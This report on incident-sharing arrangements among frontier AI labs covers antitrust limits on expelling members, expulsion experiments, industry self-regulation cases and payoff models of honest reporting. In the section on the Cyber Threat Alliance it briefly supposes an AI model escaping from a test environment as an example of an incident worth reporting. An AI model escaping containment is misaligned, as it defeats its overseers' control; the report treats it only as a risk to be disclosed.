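Suspension doesn't solve the problem of a high outside value, because a suspended lab can always leave. No penalty inside the group can make a lab lose more than it would by leaving, apart from damage to its reputation or a fine already paid as a deposit. With u at 40, a lab that leaves loses 360, so a 5 per cent chance of that is an expected loss of 18, which is less than the 20 saved. Graduated penalties therefore help when members are reluctant to punish, but they can't make membership more valuable.

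### When expelling a competitor is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. As Felstead explains, courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

The Associated Press violated the act because of how it treated outsiders. Its members could not supply their spontaneous news to non-members. If a member objected to a competitor's application to join, the competitor needed a majority vote and had to pay 10 per cent of the regular assessments that existing members in its field had paid since 1900. For a new morning newspaper in New York, that came to more than $1.4 million. The U.S. Supreme Court held that these by-laws restrained trade on their face. It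 rejected the defence that newspapers could manage without Associated Press news, since a newspaper without it was still likely to be at a disadvantage.

The U.S. Supreme Court was more lenient in the stationers' case, which concerned expulsion rather than admission. It held that expelling a member from a purchasing cooperative is not illegal per se unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. Otherwise, courts should apply the rule of reason. The lack of a hearing did not determine whether the expulsion was legal. The Court also observed that cooperatives need reasonable rules to work, and that a duty to disclose changes of ownership could be one.

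Pacific had not lost much. It could still buy from Northwest at the same price as members, and gave up only a yearly rebate, which had come to about $10,000 in a year when Pacific's sales were about $7.6 million. In the payoff model, its outside value was very high, much higher than that of a newspaper shut out of the Associated Press.

Expulsion deters best when an expelled lab has no alternative to the group, which is also when a court is most likely to object. A group containing several of the leading developers could well have market power. It is less clear that incident data is essential for competing, since xAI trains frontier models and is not listed as a Forum participant.

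Members could make expulsion hurt more by agreeing not to talk to the expelled lab privately, but that would be unwise. In a 2022 case about the Hollywood Foreign Press Association, a federal appeals court distinguished the Associated Press partly because the AP had forbidden its members to deal with outsiders, according to the citations collected in Go Syfert's *Associated Press v. United States*. Leaving members free to talk is legally safer, but it raises u.

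Suspension carries some legal risk too. In a footnote to the stationers' case, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that dealing with a competitor on worse terms might be illegal per se if it left that competitor at a severe disadvantage. In another footnote, it wrote that a court might infer that members meant to harm a rival if their stated reason for an expulsion had little to do with the cooperative's legitimate purposes. Labs could more easily rebut that inference if they kept written evidence of the breach and gave the accused lab a chance to reply.

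An expelled lab would have the money and the motive to sue, and private antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim three times their losses. Labs have already seen how little it takes to start a case. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver.

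### An exemption for sharing safety data

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper by the lawyer Nicholas Felstead, argues for legal protection for labs that share. Felstead doubts that exchanging incident reports would break existing law, and expects most safety cooperation to survive antitrust law's rule of reason. But a cautious lab may decline to share because it can't be sure that sharing is legal. Federal agencies added to this uncertainty in December 2024 when they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

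Felstead's model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange cyber-threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI, which would protect companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or mitigate a risk from a frontier model. In July 2026 Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill with a narrow exemption for labs that share threat information (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

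The 2015 act and the Institute's draft cover giving information to a competitor, but neither mentions refusing to give it, which is what expulsion amounts to. Labs could be firmly protected when they share information and still be sued for punishing a member that doesn't. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an older statute that Felstead discusses, may fit expulsion better. It applies the rule of reason to companies "making or performing a contract" for a joint research venture, and can limit damages to the actual loss. Expelling a member under such a contract might count as performing it, but a court would have to decide.

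The 2015 act is itself at risk of lapsing. Its long-term authority ran out at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, and Congress has since extended it with short renewals. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul has blocked a longer renewal because he wants to add a provision on free speech. In November 2026 industry groups asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on 8 December the act had three days left and the House had just introduced a stopgap bill to extend it.

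Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He thinks the act's definitions already cover much of what AI companies need, but would like Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

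Critics see the labs' requests for an exemption as cover for collusion. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

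Much of this criticism is aimed at a broad exemption that would let labs slow development together. Unlike a warning about a jailbreak, an agreement to slow down restricts what customers can buy. But the critics' worry applies fully to expulsion. Rivals can rarely be certain that a lab has withheld an incident, so an accusation would be a convenient excuse to expel a competitor. The largest members could also end up controlling the penalties. At the Associated Press, members who owned its bonds had extra votes, which decided who sat on the board that imposed fines and suspensions.

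The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented its contributors with the view that existing law can recognise genuine safety cooperation and that no exemption is needed. That is plausible for sharing, because the Forum's members signed their agreement without an exemption written for AI. For expulsion, it is safer to change who decides. The court order in the Associated Press case let the cooperative keep restricting admission but barred its members from setting conditions for their own competitors. Nearly all frontier labs compete with each other, so if they applied the same rule to expulsion, hardly any member could vote and outsiders would have to decide.

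## What experiments and other industries show about expulsion

A group of six labs would have good reason to forgive a free-rider, because expelling one would leave every other member with one fewer source of reports. People in experiments face a similar choice and still expel free-riders. Industry associations have been more reluctant to expel members, and one that did was punishing something much easier to see than a withheld report.

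### Experiments with a vote to expel

Economists study free-riding with public-goods games. In each period, every player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common account, which pays out equally to everyone. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, ran such a game with groups of 16 undergraduates. Each player received 10 experimental dollars per period, and each dollar in the common account paid 0.2 dollars to all 16 players. A player who contributed C therefore earned

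(10 − C) + 0.2 × (everyone's contributions)

If all the players contribute everything, each earns 32. A player who keeps their 10 while the others contribute everything earns 40, a quarter more. By coincidence, withholding also raises a member's payoff for the period by a quarter in the baseline for labs, from 80 to 100.

In some games the players could vote to expel one another after every period except the last. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player moved to a second group for the rest of the game and received only 5 dollars per period. Each player who voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents.

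| Game (15 periods) | Contributions in first period | Later contributions | Average number expelled, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | Fell to 8% | – |
| Expulsion, after a game without it | 83% | Rose to 98% | 4.5 |
| Expulsion, first game | 87% | 90–94% | 2.25 |
| Expulsion, second game in a row | 95% | Rose to 100% | 1.25 |

The percentages for the expulsion games leave out expelled players and the final period. Even counting expelled players, average earnings were higher in every game with expulsion than in any game without it.

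The groups expelled few players because votes to expel often worked as warnings. Everyone could see how many votes each player had received, and players who received a few usually contributed more in the next period. The groups expelled only the lowest contributor or the two lowest.

Expelling a player cost the others money beyond the fee. The average expelled player had put in just over 6 dollars that period, so each of the others gave up about 1.20 dollars per period. If all the players had cared only about their own earnings, and had known this about each other, nobody would have voted to expel. The threat would then have failed for the same reason it may fail among labs. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that some people want to punish free-riders even at a cost to themselves, and that this makes the threat believable to everyone else.

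But punishing cost very little real money. The fee was worth about one US cent, and the lost contributions about four cents per period. A lab's board would have much more at stake, and lawyers urging restraint.

### Groups of six

A group of 16 can easily spare one member. *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005) reports an experiment with groups of six, the same as the number of participants in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. Ninety-six students in Bonn took part, and each of the 16 groups played ten periods with expulsion allowed and ten without.

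Each player received 10 tokens per period, and every token in the common account paid 0.6 tokens to each member. If everyone contributed everything, each player earned 36 tokens in a full group of six, or 30 after one expulsion. Three votes were enough to expel a player from a full group, and an expelled player kept 10 tokens per period until the end.

The groups expelled 33 of the 96 players, about two from each group. Those who remained contributed more than 80 per cent of their tokens after the first few periods. The average was still around 70 per cent if the expelled players are counted as contributing nothing. In the games without expulsion, contributions fell sharply. Players also earned more on average with expulsion, even though it made their groups smaller.

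This is good evidence against the idea that small groups always forgive. It is also a little surprising, because in the payoff model a second expulsion leads the remaining four labs to withhold. But those labs have only a 5 per cent chance of being caught, while the students had no way to hide what they kept.

### What the players could see

In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, the screen showed each player's contributions in the current period and the previous two, along with their average so far. Each player kept the same identifying letter throughout the game, so nobody could escape a bad record. The students in Bonn also saw each member's contribution before they voted. In both experiments the chance of detection was effectively 100 per cent. At that chance of detection, the baseline lab would report even if reporting used up 90 per cent of the benefit, compared with 31 per cent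 when the chance is 5 per cent.

The players also knew that everyone had received 10, so they could tell that a player who put in 4 had kept 6. When a lab reports four incidents, other labs may not know whether it had four or forty.

The experiments therefore show that people will expel someone they know to be free-riding and that the threat of expulsion changes how others behave, but we can't infer from them whether a group can deter free-riding it can't see.

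In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, players knew that no vote would follow the fifteenth period, and contributions collapsed in that period. The drop was much sharper than in experiments where players cooperated because they had talked to each other or because high contributors had formed their own groups. Cinyabuguma and colleagues think the threat of expulsion partly replaced trust and kept it from developing. In the 2010 journal version of the Bonn experiment, Maier-Rigaud and colleagues report that expulsion significantly raised contributions except in the first and last periods.

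*Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes 15-round games in which players could expel each other only after round 5. In one version, they also voted after round 10 on whether to punish the remaining players, and the prospect of this second vote raised contributions in the rounds before it. People seem to keep contributing only while a threat still lies ahead.

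This matters for the Forum because three of its members hope to launch the Standards Authority by early 2027, and a lab that expects the Authority to replace the Forum's agreement has less to fear from expulsion in the meantime. But cooperation can restart quickly. The students whose contributions had collapsed at the end of one expulsion game began the next at 95 per cent.

### Responsible Care

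American chemical makers tried to improve their conduct without expelling anyone. They launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. AI labs have a similar problem, since one lab's accident can lead to regulation of them all.

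The chemical makers' association had about 180 members and required all of them to adopt the programme. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices, but firms set their own targets and graded their own progress. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association's policy was to revoke the membership of firms that persistently broke the rules. But it had expelled no one for this, and a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

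King and Lenox used the emissions that factories report to the federal government to test whether the programme worked. Their data covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of its size that made similar products. A factory that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its kind, even if its total emissions were small.

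King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme, though members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. There was no evidence in any of the tests that the programme helped its members improve faster, and in some tests members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so the evidence that membership slowed firms' improvement is weak.

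The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during the same years, so an association that published only its members' progress could have made the programme look successful. Outsiders would need a similar comparison with non-members to judge the Forum's statement that sharing has made its members safer.

King and Lenox's explanation is that outsiders could not easily tell careful firms from careless ones, so a careless firm could join, benefit from the other members' good reputation and change very little. A sharing arrangement between labs could have the same problem if it never expelled anyone. A lab that withheld its incidents could still cite its membership to customers and officials as a sign of its commitment to safety.

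The careful firms had reason to put up with this. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) suggests that large companies such as Dow and DuPont stayed because they gained the most from a better reputation for the industry. If they had left, the programme would probably have collapsed. The largest AI labs might likewise tolerate a free-rider to keep a group going, particularly if the group helps them persuade governments that the industry can regulate itself.

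Responsible Care resembles a group of AI labs in that competitors with a shared reputation relied on each other's word. But nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study for withheld AI incidents. They could check the association's members because federal law made both member and nonmember factories report their emissions, and they note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. A failing arrangement between labs could therefore go unnoticed for longer.

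The chemical makers later applied more pressure. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that in 1996 the board decided to disclose the names of lagging firms to its Responsible Care committee. In June 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, though the association still said it had expelled no one. This approach might appeal to labs worried about antitrust law, since they would have no expulsion to defend in court if a rival resigned. But a quiet resignation would do little harm to the rival's reputation.

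### Expelling members that refuse an audit

The companies that distribute chemicals were much stricter than the companies that make them. Their association launched its own programme in 1991, and Nash describes how it dealt with members that did not comply:

- It suspended several companies that missed the deadline for their first self-assessment in July 1992. All of them later met the requirements and rejoined.
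- In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to have an outside firm check their environmental policies by mail.
- After a vote in May 1998 to require audits on site, it expelled nine companies that refused to undergo one.

These failures were all easy to see, because the association only had to show that a company had missed a deadline or would not let an auditor in. It did not have to prove that the company had handled chemicals badly or concealed a spill. When an audit found problems, the company had a year to correct them and had to pay for a second audit. By April 2000 the auditors had completed more than 120 audits and found three companies that needed a second one.

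Labs could copy this by making refusal of an audit a ground for expulsion, since the group can see a refusal even though it can't see a withheld incident. The payoff model gives some idea of how much this would help. Suppose the outside value, u, is 40, so that the baseline lab withholds when it has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. Now suppose an auditor visits every lab in each period, which costs each lab 10, and a lab that withholds has a 50 per cent chance of being caught.

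| What the lab does | Total value to the lab |
|---|---|
| Accepts the audit and reports | 700 |
| Accepts the audit and withholds | 491 |
| Refuses the audit and is expelled after one period | 460 |

The lab now does best by reporting, and a detection chance of about 7.4 per cent would be enough to make that the better choice. A single incident that is expensive to report requires a better auditor. Expulsion would cost an honest lab 270 in this example, so the auditor would need a 37 per cent chance of finding an incident that cost 100 to report.

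The distributors accepted the audits partly because a single audit was less trouble than a different inspection for each supplier. Responsible Care already required chemical makers to check the companies that distributed their products, and distributors had grown tired of these inspections. A distributor without an audit might also have had difficulty finding suppliers, since some chemical makers had stopped dealing with distributors that did not meet their standards.

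Labs have nothing quite like this yet, but their large customers could provide it. If banks and hospitals bought models only from labs that accepted a recognised audit, an expelled lab would lose business as well as access to other labs' incident reports.

The distributors' association announced that it had expelled members but refused to name them. This weakened the threat of expulsion, because customers could not tell an expelled company from one that had never joined.

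Some evidence suggests that expulsion also affects who joins. Lenox summarises a comparison, made with Nash, of four trade-association programmes and more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. In at least one programme the more polluting firms tended to join, while in another the cleaner firms did. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members. Careless firms may stay away if they expect to be expelled, but Lenox presents this explanation as speculation, and the four programmes are a very small sample and differed in other ways. The comparison also does not show whether the threat of expulsion made members behave better.

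### Nuclear plant operators

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an association of American nuclear plant operators, assesses its members' safety. King and Lenox describe it as more successful than Responsible Care, relying on Joseph Rees, who judged that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

INPO could show its assessment of an operator to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, which could then make its own inspection. This was worse for the operator than expulsion. INPO did it twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet", and operators knew that INPO could turn to it.

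A lab can escape a sharing arrangement's penalties by leaving, but an operator that INPO reported to the regulator could not escape the regulator by leaving INPO. The other operators also lost nothing by reporting that operator, so they had less reason to forgive it.

Like INPO, a group of AI labs would have few members, each with a great deal to lose from the others' accidents. But a nuclear plant earns nothing while it is shut, which is a much heavier penalty than the fines in the American laws on reporting AI incidents. INPO also had an easier task because regulation limited competition between electricity companies, so an operator that admitted a fault to the others had less reason to worry that they would take its customers. Opening electricity markets to competition weakens that protection. INPO's success under the older rules is therefore poor evidence that companies competing for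 the same customers would remain open with each other.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance

According to MITRE, companies have traditionally shared data on cyberattacks within their own industry, either directly or through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Banks in an ISAC compete with one another, but not to sell protection against hackers. The Cyber Threat Alliance is a closer match for AI labs because its members do compete to sell that protection.

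Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec started the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) in 2014 with an informal agreement. Direct competitors almost never collaborated at the time, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*. In 2017 they turned the CTA into a formal organisation and wrote down what each member had to contribute.

Jenkins, who was the Alliance's chief analytic officer, writes in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it* that the Alliance goes further than most sharing organisations by making members contribute a certain amount to get full access. Members can't pay a fee instead, according to Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone*.

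Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017) describes an initial scoring system that required each member to earn at least 10,000 points per day. A member earned five points for each observable, such as a malicious web address, that the Alliance had not seen before, and ten more for each piece of context, such as which group was probably behind it. A member therefore needed about 667 new observables a day if each came with one piece of context, or 2,000 if none did. The Hans India (2017) also reported that members would eventually get more access if they shared more valuable data.

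Rewarding only new observables makes it harder for members to free-ride by resubmitting what others have shared. A member could still copy addresses from a public list that the Alliance had missed. But the system labels each contribution with the name of the member that sent it, so rubbish could be traced to its sender.

The Alliance later made the minimum weekly. Its chief executive, Michael Daniel, told SC Media that the requirement was in the bylaws and that the Alliance graded what members sent. It could expel a freeloader, but Daniel said, "We've never had to do that." By then its 26 members had shared 100 million observables.

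The number of expulsions can't distinguish a group in which everyone complies from one in which nobody checks. The Alliance may never have expelled anyone because the threat was enough, which would be consistent with the second expulsion game at Brown, where expulsions were lowest and contributions highest. But the chemical makers had not expelled anyone either. The two associations differed in how they checked their members. The Alliance measured contributions by computer, while the chemical makers relied on firms to grade themselves.

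The Alliance's minimum was probably also easy to meet. Security companies already collect most of this data, and software can send it. The data describes attackers, not the members' own failures, and Jenkins notes that the Alliance discourages members from sharing details about victims. The burden of reporting is therefore closer to that of sharing the firewall logs that Freudiger and colleagues studied than to that of disclosing an AI lab's near miss.

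The minimum also doesn't require members to share what matters most. Jenkins says they don't share everything with each other. A company could send thousands of ordinary web addresses every day and keep quiet about its best discovery until it had built a product around it. Some members go well beyond the minimum by letting the others read their research, usually one to three days before publication. They had done this with more than 215 reports and blog posts by the time Jenkins wrote. Jenkins attributes this to trust between the members, who meet regularly, rather than to the scoring.

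A group of labs could adopt something like the Alliance's rule for data that arrives in large quantities, such as attempted jailbreaks or accounts banned for abuse. The rule would work badly for serious incidents, because a careful lab might have none to report in a given week, and a minimum would either punish the lab or encourage it to send filler reports.

Labs could learn more from how the Alliance handled WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. Security companies assumed that it was arriving by email, and each thought it had not found the email yet. When 14 members of the Alliance compared notes, they learned that none of them had seen one. They realised that the software was spreading through a flaw in Windows, and Daniel estimates that comparing notes saved them between 24 and 72 hours.

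When members stated that they had seen nothing, the others learned something useful. Labs could make such statements compulsory. When one lab reported that a model had escaped from a test environment, the group would ask every other member whether it had ever had a similar incident, and each would have to answer yes or no by a set date. A lab that wanted to hide an incident would have to lie in writing. It could no longer say nothing and argue later, as OpenAI did about the German wiki, that no standard had required it to disclose the incident. If an employee or auditor later revealed it, the lie would give the other members much better grounds for expulsion, though asking the question would not help them find the incident themselves.

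### Conditions for expulsion to work

The cases differ in what the group could observe, what a member lost by leaving and who stood behind the rules.

| Case | What the group could observe | What a member lost by leaving | Who enforced the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Every contribution | Most of its earnings | The players, through a vote that the software carried out |
| Chemical distributors | Whether a member accepted an audit | An accepted way to reassure suppliers | The association, with outside auditors and pressure from suppliers |
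| INPO | The institute's own safety assessments | No escape from the regulator | The institute, with a federal regulator behind it |
| Cyber Threat Alliance | The amount and type of data sent | Its rivals' threat data | The Alliance's staff, using an automatic score |
| Responsible Care before 1996 | Firms' assessments of themselves | The reputation and services that came with membership | Nobody, in practice |

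No group in the table deterred misconduct it couldn't observe. The successful groups either saw members' contributions directly or brought in someone who could inspect the members. Only inspection is realistic for serious AI incidents, because the other labs can't know how many incidents a lab should be reporting.

The groups also needed members to have something to lose from expulsion. In the Cyber Threat Alliance, access to data was apparently enough, where members could build it into their products within minutes. The distributors and the nuclear operators also had to fear how outsiders would react. Pressure from outsiders is more promising for labs, because an expelled lab can use public disclosures to make up for the reports it no longer receives, but they can't make up for lost customers.

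It helped if the outside authority was independent of the members, but it did not have to be a government. King and Lenox propose that "informed outsiders" should impose penalties, partly because competitors might use penalties against each other. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King adds that effective programmes draw on the threat of regulation or pressure from non-governmental organisations, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

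The planned Standards Authority could have some of these features. Its founders want it to accredit independent auditors, so it could expel any lab that refused to admit one. It could also publish the names of expelled labs, which the chemical distributors would not do. But publishing names would matter only if customers or a regulator acted on them, and the founders intend to start without government oversight.

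## What changes when members compete for customers and staff

Nuclear operators could admit faults to one another at INPO partly because regulation limited how far they could take each other's customers. AI labs lack that protection, so a lab that reports a serious incident gives its closest competitors something to use against it. The payoff model does not yet include this disadvantage.

### The cost of telling a competitor

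The rivalry cost, k, is what a lab expects to lose to fellow members by reporting. Customers or staff may move to a rival, or the report may give away part of the lab's technical lead. This loss comes on top of the ordinary cost of reporting, so a lab reports only if

(c + k)/(b − u) ≤ dp/(1 − d + dp)

With the baseline numbers and no outside value, a lab will report incidents as long as its total cost per period is no more than 31. Staff time and legal review already cost it 20, so it will keep reporting if the rivalry cost, k, is no more than about 11. If k is 15, the total rises to 35 and the lab withholds, because reporting is then worth 650 to it over time and withholding is still worth 690.

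A rise in the chance of detection from 5 to 6 per cent would reverse this. But k varies with the incident. It is close to zero for a jailbreak that works on every lab's models and could be very high for a break-in, so rivalry mainly discourages labs from sharing the reports that others would find hardest to get elsewhere.

### When the race seems nearly over

Competition can also make labs less patient. If they come to believe that one of them will soon have a decisive lead, they will value future membership less, which means a lower discount factor. A lab that expects to win will need its rivals' reports less afterwards, and one that expects to lose may soon have no frontier models to protect.

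If d falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the highest cost that a lab will bear drops from 31 to 16.7. The ordinary cost of 20 is then too high, even with no rivalry cost. The change has the same effect as expecting the arrangement to last five periods instead of ten.

| Situation | Total reporting cost | Chance of detection needed if u = 0 | Chance of detection needed if u = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
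| Rivalry cost of 15 | 35 | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Decisive lead seems near | 20 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Both | 35 | 13.5% | 35% |

It is hard to measure how strongly the prospect of a lead motivates labs. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) studies this incentive in a model of three labs. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Devoting more improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake.

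In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule in the labs' joint interest would extend this to 69 months. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083, but no lab waits. Labs are impatient and each counts only its own share of the hazard, but this would explain turning down a reduction of only 0.0075, and Gan attributes the rest of the gap to the prize.

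That attribution is partly built into the model. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, then calculates how strong the contest must be for that choice to make sense.

Gan models speed, not incident sharing, and holds each lab's safety effort fixed. But a lab that counts only its own share of a common danger will undervalue warning its rivals for the same reason it undervalues delay. A lab trying to be first also has reason not to report a failure that took it weeks to fix, because the report could save a competitor those weeks.

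### How a lab can lie and still learn the answer

So far, this report has assumed that a lab withholds incidents only to avoid the burden of reporting them. A lab that competes with the other members may also want them to be misinformed.

Suppose four labs want to know how many incidents they have had in total. They have had 7, 3, 5 and 1, and each is meant to send its number to a trusted centre that announces the sum. If the first lab reports 0 instead of 7, the centre announces 9. Only the first lab can add back the missing 7 to get the true total of 16.

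The other labs may act on the wrong average. The third lab, with five incidents, would think it had more than twice the average of 2.25, when the true average is 4. It might delay a product to fix a problem that is close to normal for the industry.

The trick works only if the other labs are honest. If the third lab also reports 0, the announced total is 4. The first lab then calculates 11 and the third calculates 9, and both are wrong. *Sharing Information with Competitors* concludes from this reasoning that if lying is possible and labs value being the only ones to know, no lab reveals anything.

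Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, work out which questions are open to this kind of lie. They assume that each participant wants first to know the right answer and second to keep the others from knowing it. In one example, several biologists have each decoded part of a genome. Each needs the whole sequence to publish, but would rather be the sole author.

For questions with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer, they prove that participants will report honestly, if they expect the others to, unless the question has one of two weaknesses:

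- It is reversible, meaning that a lie by some participant always flips the answer, so the liar can flip it back. Adding up incidents is not a yes-or-no question, but it has the same weakness, because the first lab can always add its 7 back.
- It is dominated, meaning that one participant's input can settle the answer by itself. "Has any lab had this failure?" is such a question. A lab that has had the failure already knows that the answer is yes, so it can say no without confusing itself.

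The question "Have most labs had this failure?" has neither weakness. Suppose a lab that has had the failure says it has not, and the centre tells all five labs that most of them have not had it. The true answer is yes if two other labs had the failure, and no if only one did. The lab cannot tell which, so its lie has kept it from learning the true answer.

This matters for the compulsory yes-or-no question that the WannaCry case suggested. The labs would want to know whether any of them had seen a failure, but a lab with something to hide could answer falsely without losing any knowledge itself. The group would still have to rely mainly on the threat of later exposure to keep answers honest.

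Shoham and Tennenholtz show that a small payment can fix a dominated question. The centre could pay a little to any lab that says yes. A lab that has not had the failure would not lie for the money, because its false yes would make the announced answer yes whatever the other labs reported, and the lab would learn nothing. If the labs' experiences are independent, no payment scheme of this kind can fix a reversible question.

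The payments can be small only because Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that participants care very little about keeping others ignorant. Labs might care much more. In a later paper, McGrew, Porter and Shoham also let participants want to hide their own inputs and learn those of others. The honest-but-curious assumption allows for this curiosity about others' inputs, but it leaves out the wish to keep rivals ignorant, which gives a competitor a reason to lie.

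*Sharing Information with Competitors* gives that wish much more weight. A participant's payoff is the number of new items it learns minus the largest number any other participant learns. Suppose the four labs share full reports and no two labs have had the same incident.

| Lab | Its incidents | Payoff if all share | Payoff if the first lab withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 9 − 15 = −6 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
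| Second | 3 | 13 − 15 = −2 | 6 − 9 = −3 |
| Third | 5 | 11 − 15 = −4 | 4 − 9 = −5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 15 − 13 = 2 | 8 − 9 = −1 |

If all four labs share, the lab that contributes the most does worst, because it has the least left to learn. Three of the four would prefer that nobody shared anything, which would give each of them a payoff of 0.

The paper's remedy is to control what participants receive, so that each one gains at least as much as the others could lose if it stayed out. Such a scheme exists for three participants who can hide items but not invent them, and for larger groups if each participant must share everything or nothing. The paper left open whether one exists for a larger group whose members can hide some items and share others, as the six labs in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement can.

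### When competition favours sharing

These payoffs treat a rival's knowledge of a safety problem only as a loss, which is too pessimistic for many incidents. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, find that competing firms share more information on security breaches when customers see their products as closer substitutes.

In the model, two firms first choose how much to spend on security and how much breach information to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares information risks a leak, which would drive away some of its customers. But sharing also reassures the other firm's customers, who know that the two are working together on security. The other firm can then charge more, which lets the first firm do the same. The more similar their products are, the more the firms gain from this, because they would otherwise compete harder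 on price.

The result depends on that reassurance. If sharing made customers less willing to buy, the firms would share nothing in the model's symmetric equilibrium. The result also requires that customers not switch too readily to whichever firm spends more on security.

AI customers probably do not meet the first condition. A bank might well feel safer buying from a lab that learns from its rivals' failures, but it cannot tell such a lab from a member that reports nothing. Gal-Or and Ghose warn that firms might join an alliance and then break their promise to share. Antitrust critics would also notice that the firms in the model gain partly by charging higher prices, although society as a whole is still better off with sharing.

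Gal-Or and Ghose's treatment of customers suggests refining the rivalry cost, since customers who leave one lab may go to another. Suppose each of six labs loses 15 per period by reporting and gains 15 from the others' reports. The benefit of membership rises to 115, and a reporting cost of 35 is 30.4 per cent of that, just within the limit of 31 per cent. But Gal-Or and Ghose assume that a firm loses more by sharing than its rival gains, because some loyal customers stop buying instead of switching. If each lab gains only 10 for every 15 it loses, the cost is 31.8 per cent of the benefit and the labs withhold their reports. Even when the gains do match the losses, membership is worth more only because members exploit each other's reports, which would be an odd reason to stay honest.

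A better reason for rivals to share is that one lab's accident can harm them all. Suppose a lab that reports gains h per period from making its rivals safer. With a rivalry cost of 15, the net cost of reporting is 35 − h, and the lab reports again once h reaches about 4. If a decisive lead also seems near, h has to be above 18.

Whether h is that large depends on the accident. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, every lab would face the consequences, including any new laws. But if a rival's chatbot leaked some conversations, the other labs might gain customers. Common danger is therefore a good reason to expect labs to share warnings about catastrophic risks, but not to expect them to be candid about ordinary failures.

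Labs also share an interest in stopping outsiders from copying their models through distillation. They could compare lists of suspected copiers as they would lists of abusive accounts, and these reports, like firewall logs, would reveal little about the reporting lab's own mistakes. Members' willingness to share this data would therefore not show that they also report their own failures.

Common interests also do not always extend to the whole group. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies were lobbying together in July 2026 to make sure that lagging competitors, including Meta and SpaceXAI, would also have to comply with federal requirements. Meta is a party to the Forum's agreement, as are OpenAI and Anthropic. If two members want a third to face heavier requirements, the third has reason to be careful about what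 it tells them.

### Customers and investors

No lab has published an estimate of what it lost by disclosing an incident, so the evidence on k is indirect.

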